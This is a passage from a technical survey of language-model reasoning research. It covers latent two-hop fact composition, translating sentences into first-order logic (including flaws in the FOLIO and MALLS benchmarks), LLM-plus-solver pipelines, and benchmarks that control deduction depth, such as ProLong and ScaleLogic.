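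*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites other studies that also found the curse, both in models trained from the start on ordinary text and in models trained on large amounts of artificial text. But it is avoidable. In 2024, researchers at Meta reduced it by also training models on text in reverse order. In 2025, LLaDA, an experimental model that fills in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right, beat GPT-4o at recalling the preceding line of a poem. A reasoning model can also sometimes overcome the problem by listing likely celebrities and recalling each one's mother. The original example is probably no longer a fair test, because so many articles about the curse now mention Pfeiffer's son.

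### Joining facts without written steps

Suppose a model knows that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a town called Showing. It follows that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, which neither fact states. The inference is small, but the model has to find Hay before it can look up where Hay was born, so researchers call "Where was Russ's spouse born?" a two-hop question. If the model must answer at once, it has to do both lookups without writing any intermediate text.

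It is hard to test whether a model can combine two real facts, because it may have seen the first and last items together in training and can then answer without using the middle one. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions where this might have happened. On the remaining questions, when the best models knew both facts, they combined them about 80% of the time if the middle item was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year. An example of the second kind is a question about where the Olympics took place in the year an actress was born.

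Balesni and colleagues invented their facts, including the ones about Russ and Hay. They trained four models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 693 pairs of such facts, each in 30 wordings. For 450 pairs, the training also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models to combine facts. They kept the other 243 pairs for testing. The models knew the individual facts and did well when they could write out the intermediate step, such as "Hay", before answering. When they had to answer without writing that step, they did no better than chance.

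The order in which the layers store the facts doesn't seem to explain the failure alone. A model that finds "Hay" in its twentieth layer can't use it to look up a fact stored in the tenth. But random storage would put the facts in the right order about half the time, so if order were the only problem, accuracy should be near 50%. The model also failed when the researchers forced the right order by training only the first layers on the first facts and only later layers on the second.

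In the same experiments, Llama 3 did score above chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one, for instance that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala and that Martin Odersky created Scala. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have answered around 65% of the two-hop questions correctly if it had combined every pair it recalled. It answered about 20% correctly, which shows that a model can sometimes combine two separately learned facts in its layers, but often does not.

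Balesni and colleagues suggest that training stores "Hay" in a form that suits an answer but may not work as the start of another lookup. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a small eight-layer transformer. The model learned every individual fact, but it could combine a new pair only if the second fact had already served as a second step during training. Otherwise, its upper layers turned whatever they received into an answer. When the researchers made the model pass its results through the same layers twice, it could combine the other pairs too.

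Model size and training also affect the results. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, began to beat guessing on a very simple two-hop question about birth years. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

Larger commercial models did much better in Greenblatt's tests. He asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-hop questions, the scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Gemini has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden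 reasoning had greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

The scores for Gemini and Opus 4 are somewhat higher because the question was followed by filler, a string of numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini got 46% of two-hop and 18% of three-hop questions right. The filler contains no information about the answer and doesn't add layers, but it presumably helps by giving the model more positions at which to work in parallel.

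These scores fall faster than independent errors would predict. If each of Gemini's lookups had the same independent chance of success, 60% on two hops would imply about 46% on three and 36% on four, but it scored 34% and near chance. The main difficulty seems to be that each lookup depends on the one before. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when it had to recall two numbers and add them, but 7.3% when it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, it answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and over 75% of four-hop ones. The model can attend to facts in the prompt at every layer, which may make them easier to chain.

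Newer models can follow longer chains. On a test with chains of up to ten lookups, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports 63% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, both without written reasoning. Rohan Subramani, in an informal comparison from September 2026, wrote new questions that depend mainly on memory. One starts from Belgrade's airport, which bears the name of an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Subramani then replaced "Belgrade" with longer and longer descriptions of it:

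| How the question identifies Belgrade | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The last change adds only a well-known fact about Einstein, so the extra step probably caused the drop from 62% to 20%. Each row covers a single question asked 20 or 50 times, and other questions might give quite different percentages. Subramani suspects that Astra improved because it is a looped transformer, which runs text through some of its layers more than once, much like the remedy in the eight-layer model. He says OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence.

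A right answer doesn't prove that a model took the steps a person would. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, two documents and a question that needed both. One question was about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second gives her position. The researchers discarded questions that the models could answer without both documents. They also asked about each step separately.

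When the questions were in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, the model got the first step wrong when asked about it alone in 33% of the cases where its final answer was correct. With everything in English, the figure was 7%. The first document's words still contributed substantially to the answer, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added other documents on similar topics. Apparently, the model could use the information about the actress without being able to name her when asked. Spelling may explain some of these failures, since foreign names can be written in several ways in Chinese. The model also got both steps right separately in up to 18% of the cases where its final answer was wrong. Studies of models' internals have found circuits for two-hop recall alongside shortcuts, so one model can contain both.

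Language models are usually good at retrieving a fact that is well known or shares words with the question. They are less accurate when the connection is indirect, and less accurate still when one lookup depends on another and they can't write down the intermediate result. Writing it down removes most of the difficulty of linking lookups. Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on Greenblatt's questions when it had to answer immediately, but with written reasoning it got 96.8% right, including over 95% of the four-hop questions. Failure to combine facts in a single pass is therefore weak evidence that a model can't infer, though a model that writes out its steps also has to work from an increasingly long text.

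## Tests of translating between ordinary language, logic and code

A model may have to rewrite the facts it finds before it can use them, as with the handbook sentence about the archive room. Translation into logic is a convenient test of this ability because a solver can usually decide whether two formulas mean the same thing, which no program can do as exactly for two English sentences.

### One sentence and its possible formulas

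Suppose a university has the rule "Dana passes only if every examiner approves some chapter." One translation into first-order logic is:

Passes(dana) → ∀x (Examiner(x) → ∃y (Chapter(y) ∧ Approves(x, y)))

Here ∀x means "for every x", ∃y means "there is a y such that", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if ... then". In words, if Dana passes, then for every examiner there is a chapter that the examiner approves.

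A translator who reads "only if" as "if" will reverse the implication, as with "only" in the handbook sentence. A solver would then conclude from the examiners' approval that Dana has passed.

"Every" and "some" cause a different problem. The formula above lets each examiner approve a different chapter, but the sentence could also mean that one chapter must satisfy them all:

Passes(dana) → ∃y (Chapter(y) ∧ ∀x (Examiner(x) → Approves(x, y)))

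If Dana has passed, the second formula implies that some chapter has everyone's approval, but the first does not. Logicians call this an ambiguity of scope. Both formulas are good translations, so a test that accepts only one will mark some correct answers wrong.

Readers also assume things that the sentence leaves out, such as that the chapters are Dana's and that she has at least one examiner. Neither formula includes these assumptions. If there are no examiners, "every examiner approves some chapter" counts as true in modern logic, so Dana can pass without anyone's approval.

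Finally, the translator has to choose the vocabulary. A single symbol, ApprovesSomeChapter(x), would be accurate but leave no way to specify later which chapter an examiner approved. A survey by Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, therefore treats choosing the vocabulary and writing the formula as separate tasks. It found no work that directly evaluates how well models choose the vocabulary.

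### Why two benchmarks disagreed

For some time, the two main benchmarks for translating ordinary language into logic gave contradictory results. GPT-4 scored about 52% on FOLIO, a set of 487 short stories that experts wrote and translated into logic. It scored about 80% on MALLS, a set of 28,000 sentences paired with formulas, all generated by GPT-4 itself. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, traced much of the disagreement to how the translations were scored.

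FOLIO had the model translate a whole story and a conclusion into logical formulas, then used a solver to check whether the conclusion followed from the story. One mistranslated sentence could make the verdict wrong, and the score did not distinguish a story with one such sentence from a story with six. Wrong formulas could also produce the right verdict by luck.

MALLS compared each formula with a reference formula, but it ignored the difference between "every" and "some". It listed the possible combinations of true and false for the parts of the two formulas and counted how often the formulas agreed. "Some country in the EU is an EU country" could therefore score 100% as a translation of "Every country in the EU is an EU country". A correct translation that used one symbol for "country in the EU", where the reference used two, scored only 87.5%. The 80% was the average of these similarity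 scores, not the share of translations that were right.

Brunello and his colleagues at the University of Udine designed a stricter test. They gave each model a sentence and a list of symbols with their meanings, and used the solver Z3 to check whether the model's formula was logically equivalent to the reference formula. The sentences came from FOLIO and from a private collection of logic exercises with carefully checked answers. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, translated 94% of the exercises and 80% of the FOLIO sentences correctly. GPT-4o-mini scored 84% on the exercises and 73% on FOLIO. By the MALLS measure, it would have scored 91% on the same FOLIO sentences.

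Some of the remaining errors were in FOLIO itself. Brunello and colleagues examined 302 sentences that both OpenAI models had got wrong in all five attempts, and found that the reference formula was wrong for 93 of them. For "Some musicians love music", FOLIO had:

∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music))

This formula means that something exists that loves music *if* it is a musician. An "if ... then" statement with a false condition counts as true, so a single table makes the formula true, because a table is not a musician. o3-mini correctly used "and" in place of the arrow.

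### Correcting the answers

The Udine group then checked the benchmarks by hand. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) reports that 117 of 275 FOLIO entries (42.5%) and 42 of 100 MALLS entries contained a wrong formula. Most of these formulas were grammatical but had the wrong meaning. About 18% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries also contained a sentence with more than one defensible translation.

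Models scored much higher with the corrected answers:

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

On unambiguous entries alone, Gemma 4 scored 82.7% on FOLIO and 93.9% on MALLS. The researchers also corrected the lists of symbols they gave the models, so part of the improvement may have come from better questions as well as fairer marking. The corrections involve judgement too. For 9.1% of the FOLIO entries, the two reviewers initially disagreed about whether the original formula was right.

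These lower scores come from a harder test than o3-mini's 80%. The corrected FOLIO set includes 73 stories of about six sentences each, and a story counts as correct only if every sentence is translated correctly. Translation errors therefore compound, much as errors in a chain of inferences do. A model that translated 80% of sentences correctly, with independent errors, would get only about 26% of six-sentence stories right.

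### Is it more than matching similar text?

A model might translate well by recalling similar sentences and their formulas, since FOLIO is public. In the 2025 study, Brunello and colleagues tested this by creating up to eight altered copies of each reference formula, each with a single change, such as "or" in place of "and", or "some" in place of "every". The model had to pick the formula that matched the sentence. Qwen3-8B picked correctly for 96% of the logic exercises and 92% of the FOLIO sentences, and o3-mini for 100% and 95%.

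The researchers gave the same task to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a search model that Alibaba built from the same base model as Qwen3-8B. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a search program picks the text whose numbers are closest to those of the query. This method was right for only 46% of the exercises and 44% of the FOLIO sentences. Adding an instruction that described the task raised those scores to 55% and 76%. Changing one symbol in a formula can reverse its meaning while barely changing how it looks. Whatever method Qwen3-8B uses to translate, it is more sensitive to logical form than this sort of similarity search.

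Some models were better at translating a sentence into a correct formula than at recognizing that two different formulas meant the same thing. The researchers mixed the reference formula with an equivalent version and several others that meant something else, then asked the models to rank them by how closely they matched the sentence. For the logic exercises, o3-mini put the two correct formulas at the top 98% of the time. GPT-4o-mini did so only 57% of the time, although it had translated 84% of the same sentences correctly.

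### Checking translations

Models can help people find bad translations. In the 2026 audit, Brunello and colleagues had Gemma 4 judge the original FOLIO and MALLS formulas. It rejected only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas. It accepted about half of all the formulas, and over 97% of those were right. If a person who made no mistakes corrected the most suspicious FOLIO entries first, they would need to review 20% of the entries to make 90% of the set correct, compared with 76% in random order. For MALLS, 5% would be enough.

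But a model that checks a translation can make the same mistake as the model that wrote it. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) instead uses a conventional grammar program, whose rules linguists wrote by hand. The program produces several possible meanings of an English sentence, including those that differ in the scopes of "every" and "some". Z3 then checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. The check gives no verdict if the program cannot work through all the possible meanings or does not cover a construction in the sentence.

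This method was almost always right when it gave a verdict, both on three sets of logic problems and on a new set designed to be difficult. When Clark and Katz used it to screen translations before passing them to a solver, every answer the system gave was correct. This reliability is useful, but the system achieves it partly by declining to answer some problems.

Models were much worse at repairing rejected translations. They fixed 4.8% without feedback and 22.8% when the program identified the error. Even when it displayed the closest acceptable formula, they fixed only 62.6%.

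### Leaving the inference to a solver

If models are good at translation but not at reasoning, it makes sense to have the model translate the problem and a solver draw the conclusions. Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, established this approach. According to the survey by Brunello and colleagues, such systems can outperform a model solving multi-step problems by itself.

The solver's inferences are sound however many steps they take, so almost all mistakes come from the translation. McGinness and Baumgartner wrote in an earlier paper, *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning* (2024), that errors in the reasoning process are no longer relevant, and that the model only has to choose the right evidence and translate it. The solver reports an error if the formula breaks the rules of the formal language, but if the formula is grammatical and wrong, it answers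 the wrong question without warning. The choice of formal language also matters, and *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) studies how it affects such systems.

McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, tested the arrangement with three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card. They used 300 puzzles from PrOntoQA, a generator introduced in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) to test written reasoning. There were 100 puzzles each for one, two and three steps of reasoning. In one puzzle, the model must decide whether Alex is luminous from 17 statements, including "Each sheep is a feline", "Every feline is a snake", "Each snake is luminous" and "Alex is a sheep". The statements contradict ordinary knowledge on purpose, and most are irrelevant.

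The model rewrote every statement in a fixed form, such as "For all x, if x is a Feline, then x is a Snake." A simple program turned these sentences into input for Z3, which decides whether a set of statements can all be true together. For example, if the premises and "Alex is not luminous" cannot all be true together, Alex must be luminous. In some trials, the researchers ran Z3 once with the question's statement and once with its negation. Each puzzle has a definite answer, so if both runs gave the same result, the translation was faulty and the model had to try again.

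| Model, with Z3 | Three examples | Three examples and repair | One example and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4, 14 billion parameters | 99.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Falcon 3, 10 billion | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98.3% |

Z3 needed at most ten milliseconds to solve a puzzle. The small models with Z3 were more accurate than DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, and used about a fifth as much computation.

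These results show that small models can translate problems of this kind well enough for a solver to find the answers. McGinness and Baumgartner did not test the small models without Z3, so the results do not show that inference was what had limited them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% on the puzzles without a solver when prompted to work forward from the facts.

The translation was also unusually easy. PrOntoQA produces its sentences from templates, so the model only had to turn each template back into a rule or a fact. The sentences had no nested quantifiers like those in the rule about Dana, and no unstated assumptions. The prompt specified the exact form to use and warned against the most common mistakes. An error in translating an irrelevant statement would usually not change the answer.

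When the researchers replaced the generator's concepts and names with new ones, such as "angel" for "animal", Falcon's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 93%. Phi4 still scored 99.3% and Gemma 3 scored 100%. The logical forms had not changed, so Falcon's earlier score apparently depended somewhat on familiar vocabulary.

On less regular text, translation errors would limit the whole system. o3-mini translated 94% of sentences correctly in the logic exercises. At that rate, a model would translate ten necessary premises without a mistake only about 54% of the time, if its errors were independent. A solver stops errors from compounding over inference steps, but not over premises. So combining a translator with a solver helps most when a few clear rules have many consequences, and least when the answer depends on many pages of ordinary prose.

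### Translating between programming languages

A translated program should do the same thing as the original, and one can test this by running both on the same inputs. Much of the translation is simple substitution, since most programming languages have loops, conditions and functions. It becomes difficult when similar expressions follow different rules in different languages.

In Python, for example, the whole-number division -7 // 2 gives -4, because Python rounds the result down. The obvious Java translation, -7 / 2, gives -3, because Java drops the fraction. The results match when both numbers are positive, so a test without negative numbers would not reveal the mistake. Python's whole numbers can also grow as large as memory allows, while an ordinary Java integer above 2,147,483,647 wraps around and becomes negative.

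A good translator therefore has to know the semantics of both languages and work out which differences matter in the program. The simple substitution is fine if the program only divides positive numbers, but establishing that the numbers are always positive may take several steps of inference about where they come from. A score for code translation depends heavily on how thoroughly the tests cover such cases. Passing the tests shows that two programs agree on the inputs tried, whereas Z3's check of two logical formulas covers every possible case.

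### Rewriting that is really inference

Some logical operations look even more like simple rewriting. From "All mammals are animals", one can derive:

- "Some animals are mammals", by conversion, which swaps the two terms
- "No mammals are non-animals", by obversion, which switches between affirmative and negative and replaces the second term with its opposite
- "All non-animals are non-mammals", by contraposition, which swaps the terms and replaces both with their opposites

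Each operation changes only a few words, but its validity depends on the form of the sentence. For example, "Some animals are not mammals" is true, but swapping its terms gives the false sentence "Some mammals are not animals". In the first example, conversion also had to weaken "all" to "some", so the result contains less information than the original and is an inference rather than a translation.

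Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Inference*, built a benchmark called IIBench from such operations. In one part, the model carries out an operation or says that no valid result exists. In the other, it takes one sentence as true and judges whether a second sentence with the same terms is true, false or undetermined. The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including these:

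| Model | Carrying out operations | Judging a second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| o3 | 97.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.4% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.4% | 55.6% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models are unreliable at elementary logic. But much of the evidence about the two best models depends on a disputed convention. In traditional logic, "All S are P" implies that some S exist. In modern first-order logic it does not, which is why Dana could pass if she had no examiners. IIBench uses the traditional rule, and its prompts specify "classical categorical logic".

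On the second part of the test, o3 scored between 23% and 38% on the four kinds of question whose answers depend on the traditional assumption, and at least 98.8% on the other eight. o3 seems usually to have applied modern logic, under which "undetermined" is correct for all four. But it was inconsistent, because it converted "All S are P" into "Some P are S" 96.8% of the time, and that step needs the same assumption. Perhaps the name of the operation led it to apply the textbook rule.

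Gemini's one clear failure is also doubtful. It scored 10% on the contraposition of sentences like "No fish are mammals", which have no valid contraposition according to the answer key. But under IIBench's own rules, one can infer "All fish are non-mammals", then "Some non-mammals are fish", then "Some non-mammals are not non-fish". This last sentence is a contraposition of the first, with "no" weakened to "some ... not", so a model that gave it would lose marks for a valid inference.

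Other failures do not depend on the convention, because the models answered equivalent questions inconsistently. Given "All S are P", GPT-4.1 correctly judged "No S are P" to be false 73.3% of the time but judged "Some S are P" to be true only 16% of the time, even though "No S are P" is false exactly when some S are P. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar gap. Given "No S are P", it rejected "All S are P" 82.8% of the time but accepted "Some S are not P" only 18.2% of the time.

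Some of the low scores in the first part probably reflect a failure of retrieval. When the researchers added a definition of contraposition and an example to the prompt, accuracy rose by 74 percentage points for models with around 70 billion parameters. Many of those models could apparently carry out the operation once the prompt explained the term.

Jiang and colleagues argue that these operations are the foundation of more complex reasoning, partly because models that did well on IIBench also did well on other logic tests. That correlation comes from only eight models, and larger models tend to do better on both. Their training experiment is more informative. Training on these operations alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on them from 39% to 91%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 31% to 90%. Both models also improved on seven other reasoning tests, mostly by a few percentage points. But on syllogisms,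 which require combining two premises instead of drawing a conclusion from one sentence, Qwen's accuracy fell from 35% to 32.1% and Llama's from 33.5% to 31.9%.

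## Tests of deduction with a controlled number of steps

Rewriting one sentence takes a single step, and a syllogism takes little more. To find out how many steps a model can handle, researchers write a program that generates logic problems with a chosen proof depth. They give the model many problems at each depth and plot its accuracy against depth. Each problem is new, so the model cannot have memorized the answer.

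PrOntoQA, whose puzzles small models translated almost perfectly for a solver, lets researchers control the number of deduction steps, but they originally used it only up to five. ProofWriter, an older test with facts and rules in simple English, also stops at five.

### ProLong

In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested models on deductions up to a depth of 22. They wrote the problems of their test, ProLong, in Prolog, a logic programming language, so that ambiguous English and familiar subjects could not affect the results.

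A Prolog rule starts with its conclusion, followed by the sign ":-", which means "if", and then the conditions. Capital letters stand for any object, while c1 and c2 are particular objects. This small program follows part of one of the paper's examples, with the names changed:

- f(X, Y) :- g(X), h(Y).
- h(X) :- k(X).
- k(X) :- m(X).
- g(c1).
- g(c2).
- m(c1).

The first line means that f holds for X and Y if g holds for X and h holds for Y. The last three lines are facts. Proving f(c2, c1) requires g(c2) and h(c1). The first is a fact. The second follows from k(c1), which follows from the fact m(c1). The proof derives k(c1), then h(c1), then f(c2, c1), so its depth is three.

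Swapping the objects gives f(c1, c2), which requires m(c2). That fact is missing, so the right answer is "unprovable". The two queries contain the same symbols, so only a model that tracks the order of the objects can tell them apart.

The generator works backwards from a query. It creates a rule that would prove the query, then a rule for each condition of that rule, and so on until the longest branch reaches the chosen depth, where it adds facts. It then copies the facts for other objects and changes one object in one of the copies, so that a second query fails because a single fact is missing. Each conclusion has only one rule, so the model never has to choose between rules or backtrack. Each program has one provable and one unprovable query, so guessing would score 50%. There are 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, which makes 2,400 problems.

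Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models, all released in 2026. All eight were nearly perfect on the shallowest problems, but most scored close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 until depth 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20. If it guessed whenever it could not find the answer, it solved only about a third of the problems at that depth.

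Most of the models answered "unprovable" more often as depth increased. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the models with downloadable weights, wrongly called 97 of the 100 provable queries unprovable. It was right about 91 of the unprovable ones, but the missing fact appeared in its chain of thought in only 11% of those cases.

GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times at that depth. In 34 of those answers it identified the missing fact, in 21 it said that something was missing which the program could prove, in 15 its explanation was vague, and in 14 it gave none. These counts are approximate, because OpenAI releases only summaries of the model's reasoning, and the researchers used GPT-5.5 itself to classify them, checking a tenth by hand. Even so, many of the correct answers were apparently lucky.

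### What a depth of 22 involves

Proof depth counts only the longest branch, so it considerably understates the number of steps in ProLong's proofs, which have many branches because most rules have several conditions. A complete proof uses each rule once, and a typical program has 95 rules at depth 10, 666 at depth 16 and 2,424 at depth 22. The weaker models therefore fail on proofs with one or two hundred rule applications, while GPT-5.5 remains accurate on proofs with several hundred.

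GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini also wrote surprisingly little, averaging fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth when they could have written 64,000. At depth 22, the program is about 62,000 tokens long, and a proof depends on all of its rules and about half of its facts. Copying out those lines alone would take more than 20,000 tokens, so the models cannot have written out the whole proof. At the greatest depths, then, they often answered without finishing the derivation, which is different from making a mistake in a long one.

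The two Qwen3.5 models, by contrast, wrote more as the problems got deeper and often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a higher output limit might improve the results. They did not let the models use tools. A tool would have made the test trivial, since an ordinary Prolog interpreter solves the largest problems in about half a second.

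Deeper problems also come with longer texts, which could lower accuracy by themselves. To separate the two, the researchers generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about conclusions at different depths within each one. Four models with downloadable weights answered these questions. Their average accuracy was:

| Proof depth | Original test | Tokens in original test | Same programs for all depths (about 2,600 tokens) |
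|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% |

With the text held constant, accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points from depth 0 to depth 10. The longer text lowered accuracy by almost 14 points even at depth 0, where the model only has to check whether the program contains a certain fact. Many of the apparent inference failures in the original test may therefore be retrieval failures. The experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of the total number of steps, because a deeper conclusion in the same program also depends on more rules.

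### Training a small model to go deeper

ProLong shows where existing models fail, but not whether training could change that. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this question with ScaleLogic, a generator that controls the depth of the proof and the kind of logic separately. Each problem lists facts and rules in English, with invented words for the properties, and offers four statements, exactly one of which follows. The generator builds a complete proof of each statement, then removes or alters one premise in three of the proofs. The wrong statements therefore have nearly as much support as the right one, and the model has to look for a proof of each.

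The simplest problems use only "if ... then". Harder versions add "and", then "not", "or" and "for all". Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. For each maximum depth D, they counted the training steps T the model needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems. The results fitted a power law, T ∝ D^γ, with γ = 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as much training in the simplest logic and six times as much in the richest.

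The choice and order of training problems also affected γ. In the logic with "if ... then" and "and", γ was 1.70 when the training mixed all depths evenly, 1.33 when it began with shallow problems and gradually added deeper ones, and 2.36 when it used only the deepest. A power law fitted the data better than an exponential curve, so training showed no sign of suddenly becoming ineffective within the depths tested.

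In the richest logic, the small model still scored 40% on problems of depth 28. Of six much larger models that attempted the same kind of problem without this training, only Qwen3.5-397B, which has about a hundred times as many parameters, did as well. The comparison is rough because the larger models attempted only 30 problems at each depth, so a score of 40% is 12 right answers, and guessing would give seven or eight.

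The reinforcement training also raised the model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 49.4% to 60.1%. A copy of the model trained instead to imitate correct proofs of up to eight steps scored 97% on new logic problems of that kind, but its average on the other tests fell to 24%. Wang and colleagues also used a theorem prover to check the reinforcement-trained model's chains of thought that led to correct answers, and found that 94.6% of the statements followed from the premises.

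The training let the models solve deeper problems but did not remove the limit. Even the models trained on the deepest problems were close to guessing at about three times their training depth. This fits Kambhampati's idea of an inference horizon, and it is hard to explain if the models had fully learned the rules and only needed more room to write.

### Do depth labels mean what they say?

A program that generates test problems normally sets a problem's depth by inventing a proof and presenting its premises as the problem, but the solver may find a shorter proof. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) calls the invented proof "planted" and measures which steps are mandatory, meaning that no proof can reach the conclusion without them.

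Suppose the premises are a, a → b, b → c, c → d, d → e and e → f, and the goal is f. Applying modus ponens five times proves it. A solver can also join two implications first, turning a → b and b → c into a → c. If the rules of inference allow this, there are 42 ways to combine the six premises, and no single step appears in all of them. Every proof has five steps, but a solver can finish in fewer rounds by joining several pairs at once. This is the doubling method that lets a transformer look eight levels up a staff list in three rounds.

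Because such shortcuts depend on the allowed rules, Juran and colleagues fixed a set of rules for each test. ProofWriter's depth labels were accurate, with an average of 4.7 mandatory steps in problems of depth 5. The labels of FLD×2, a collection of automatically generated logic problems, were much less informative. Its problems of depth 5 averaged only 2.1 mandatory steps, and their shortest proofs averaged 3.1 steps. In Blocks World, 84% of the moves in the shortest plans were unavoidable. Disguising the words, as Kambhampati's group did, does not change the structure of these problems.

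ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles with clues such as who lives next to whom. Models' accuracy drops sharply once a puzzle has more than about ten million possible arrangements. Juran and colleagues found that 71% of the cells they examined in these puzzles had no mandatory step. Such cells can still be hard to fill in. The solver usually needs the same clues whichever way it proceeds, but can combine them in different orders, so a correct cell is weak evidence that a model has followed any particular line of reasoning.

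The wording of FLD×2 caused some errors. It often states a general rule with "something", as in "Something that is a cat is an animal", and models tended to read this as a statement about one thing. Replacing "something" with "everything" raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, from 59% to 66% on the affected problems. This gain is only slightly larger than its margin of error, but at least some failures on this reasoning test were probably failures of transformation.

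Juran and colleagues then built problems in which every planted step is mandatory, with between 1 and 20 steps. The model had to say whether the premises proved a statement, contradicted it or left it open. The results below are for the statements that the premises proved or contradicted:

| Mandatory steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 89% | 40% | 13% | 10% |
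| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

gpt-oss-120b scored well below what guessing would give because it usually answered that the premises left the question open. Whenever the researchers traced such an error by hand, the premise that the model had reported missing was in the text. The same habit appeared in ProLong. Longer texts were not the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell with depth among problems with fewer than 15 premises, from 58% with up to seven steps to 17% with 13 or more.

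With low reasoning effort, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored perfectly even on problems where every proof needs at least 20 steps. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro did badly on ProLong beyond depth 10, but those proofs have a hundred or more rule applications, most of them off the longest branch. A depth of 10 on one test can therefore be much harder than 20 steps on another.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

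Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* used puzzles instead of logic problems. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The minimum number of moves for n disks is 2ⁿ − 1, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A simple program checked each model's list of moves.

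The accuracy of the models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, began to collapse at seven or eight disks. When the researchers put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, accuracy collapsed at about the same point. This suggests that finding a plan was not the main difficulty.

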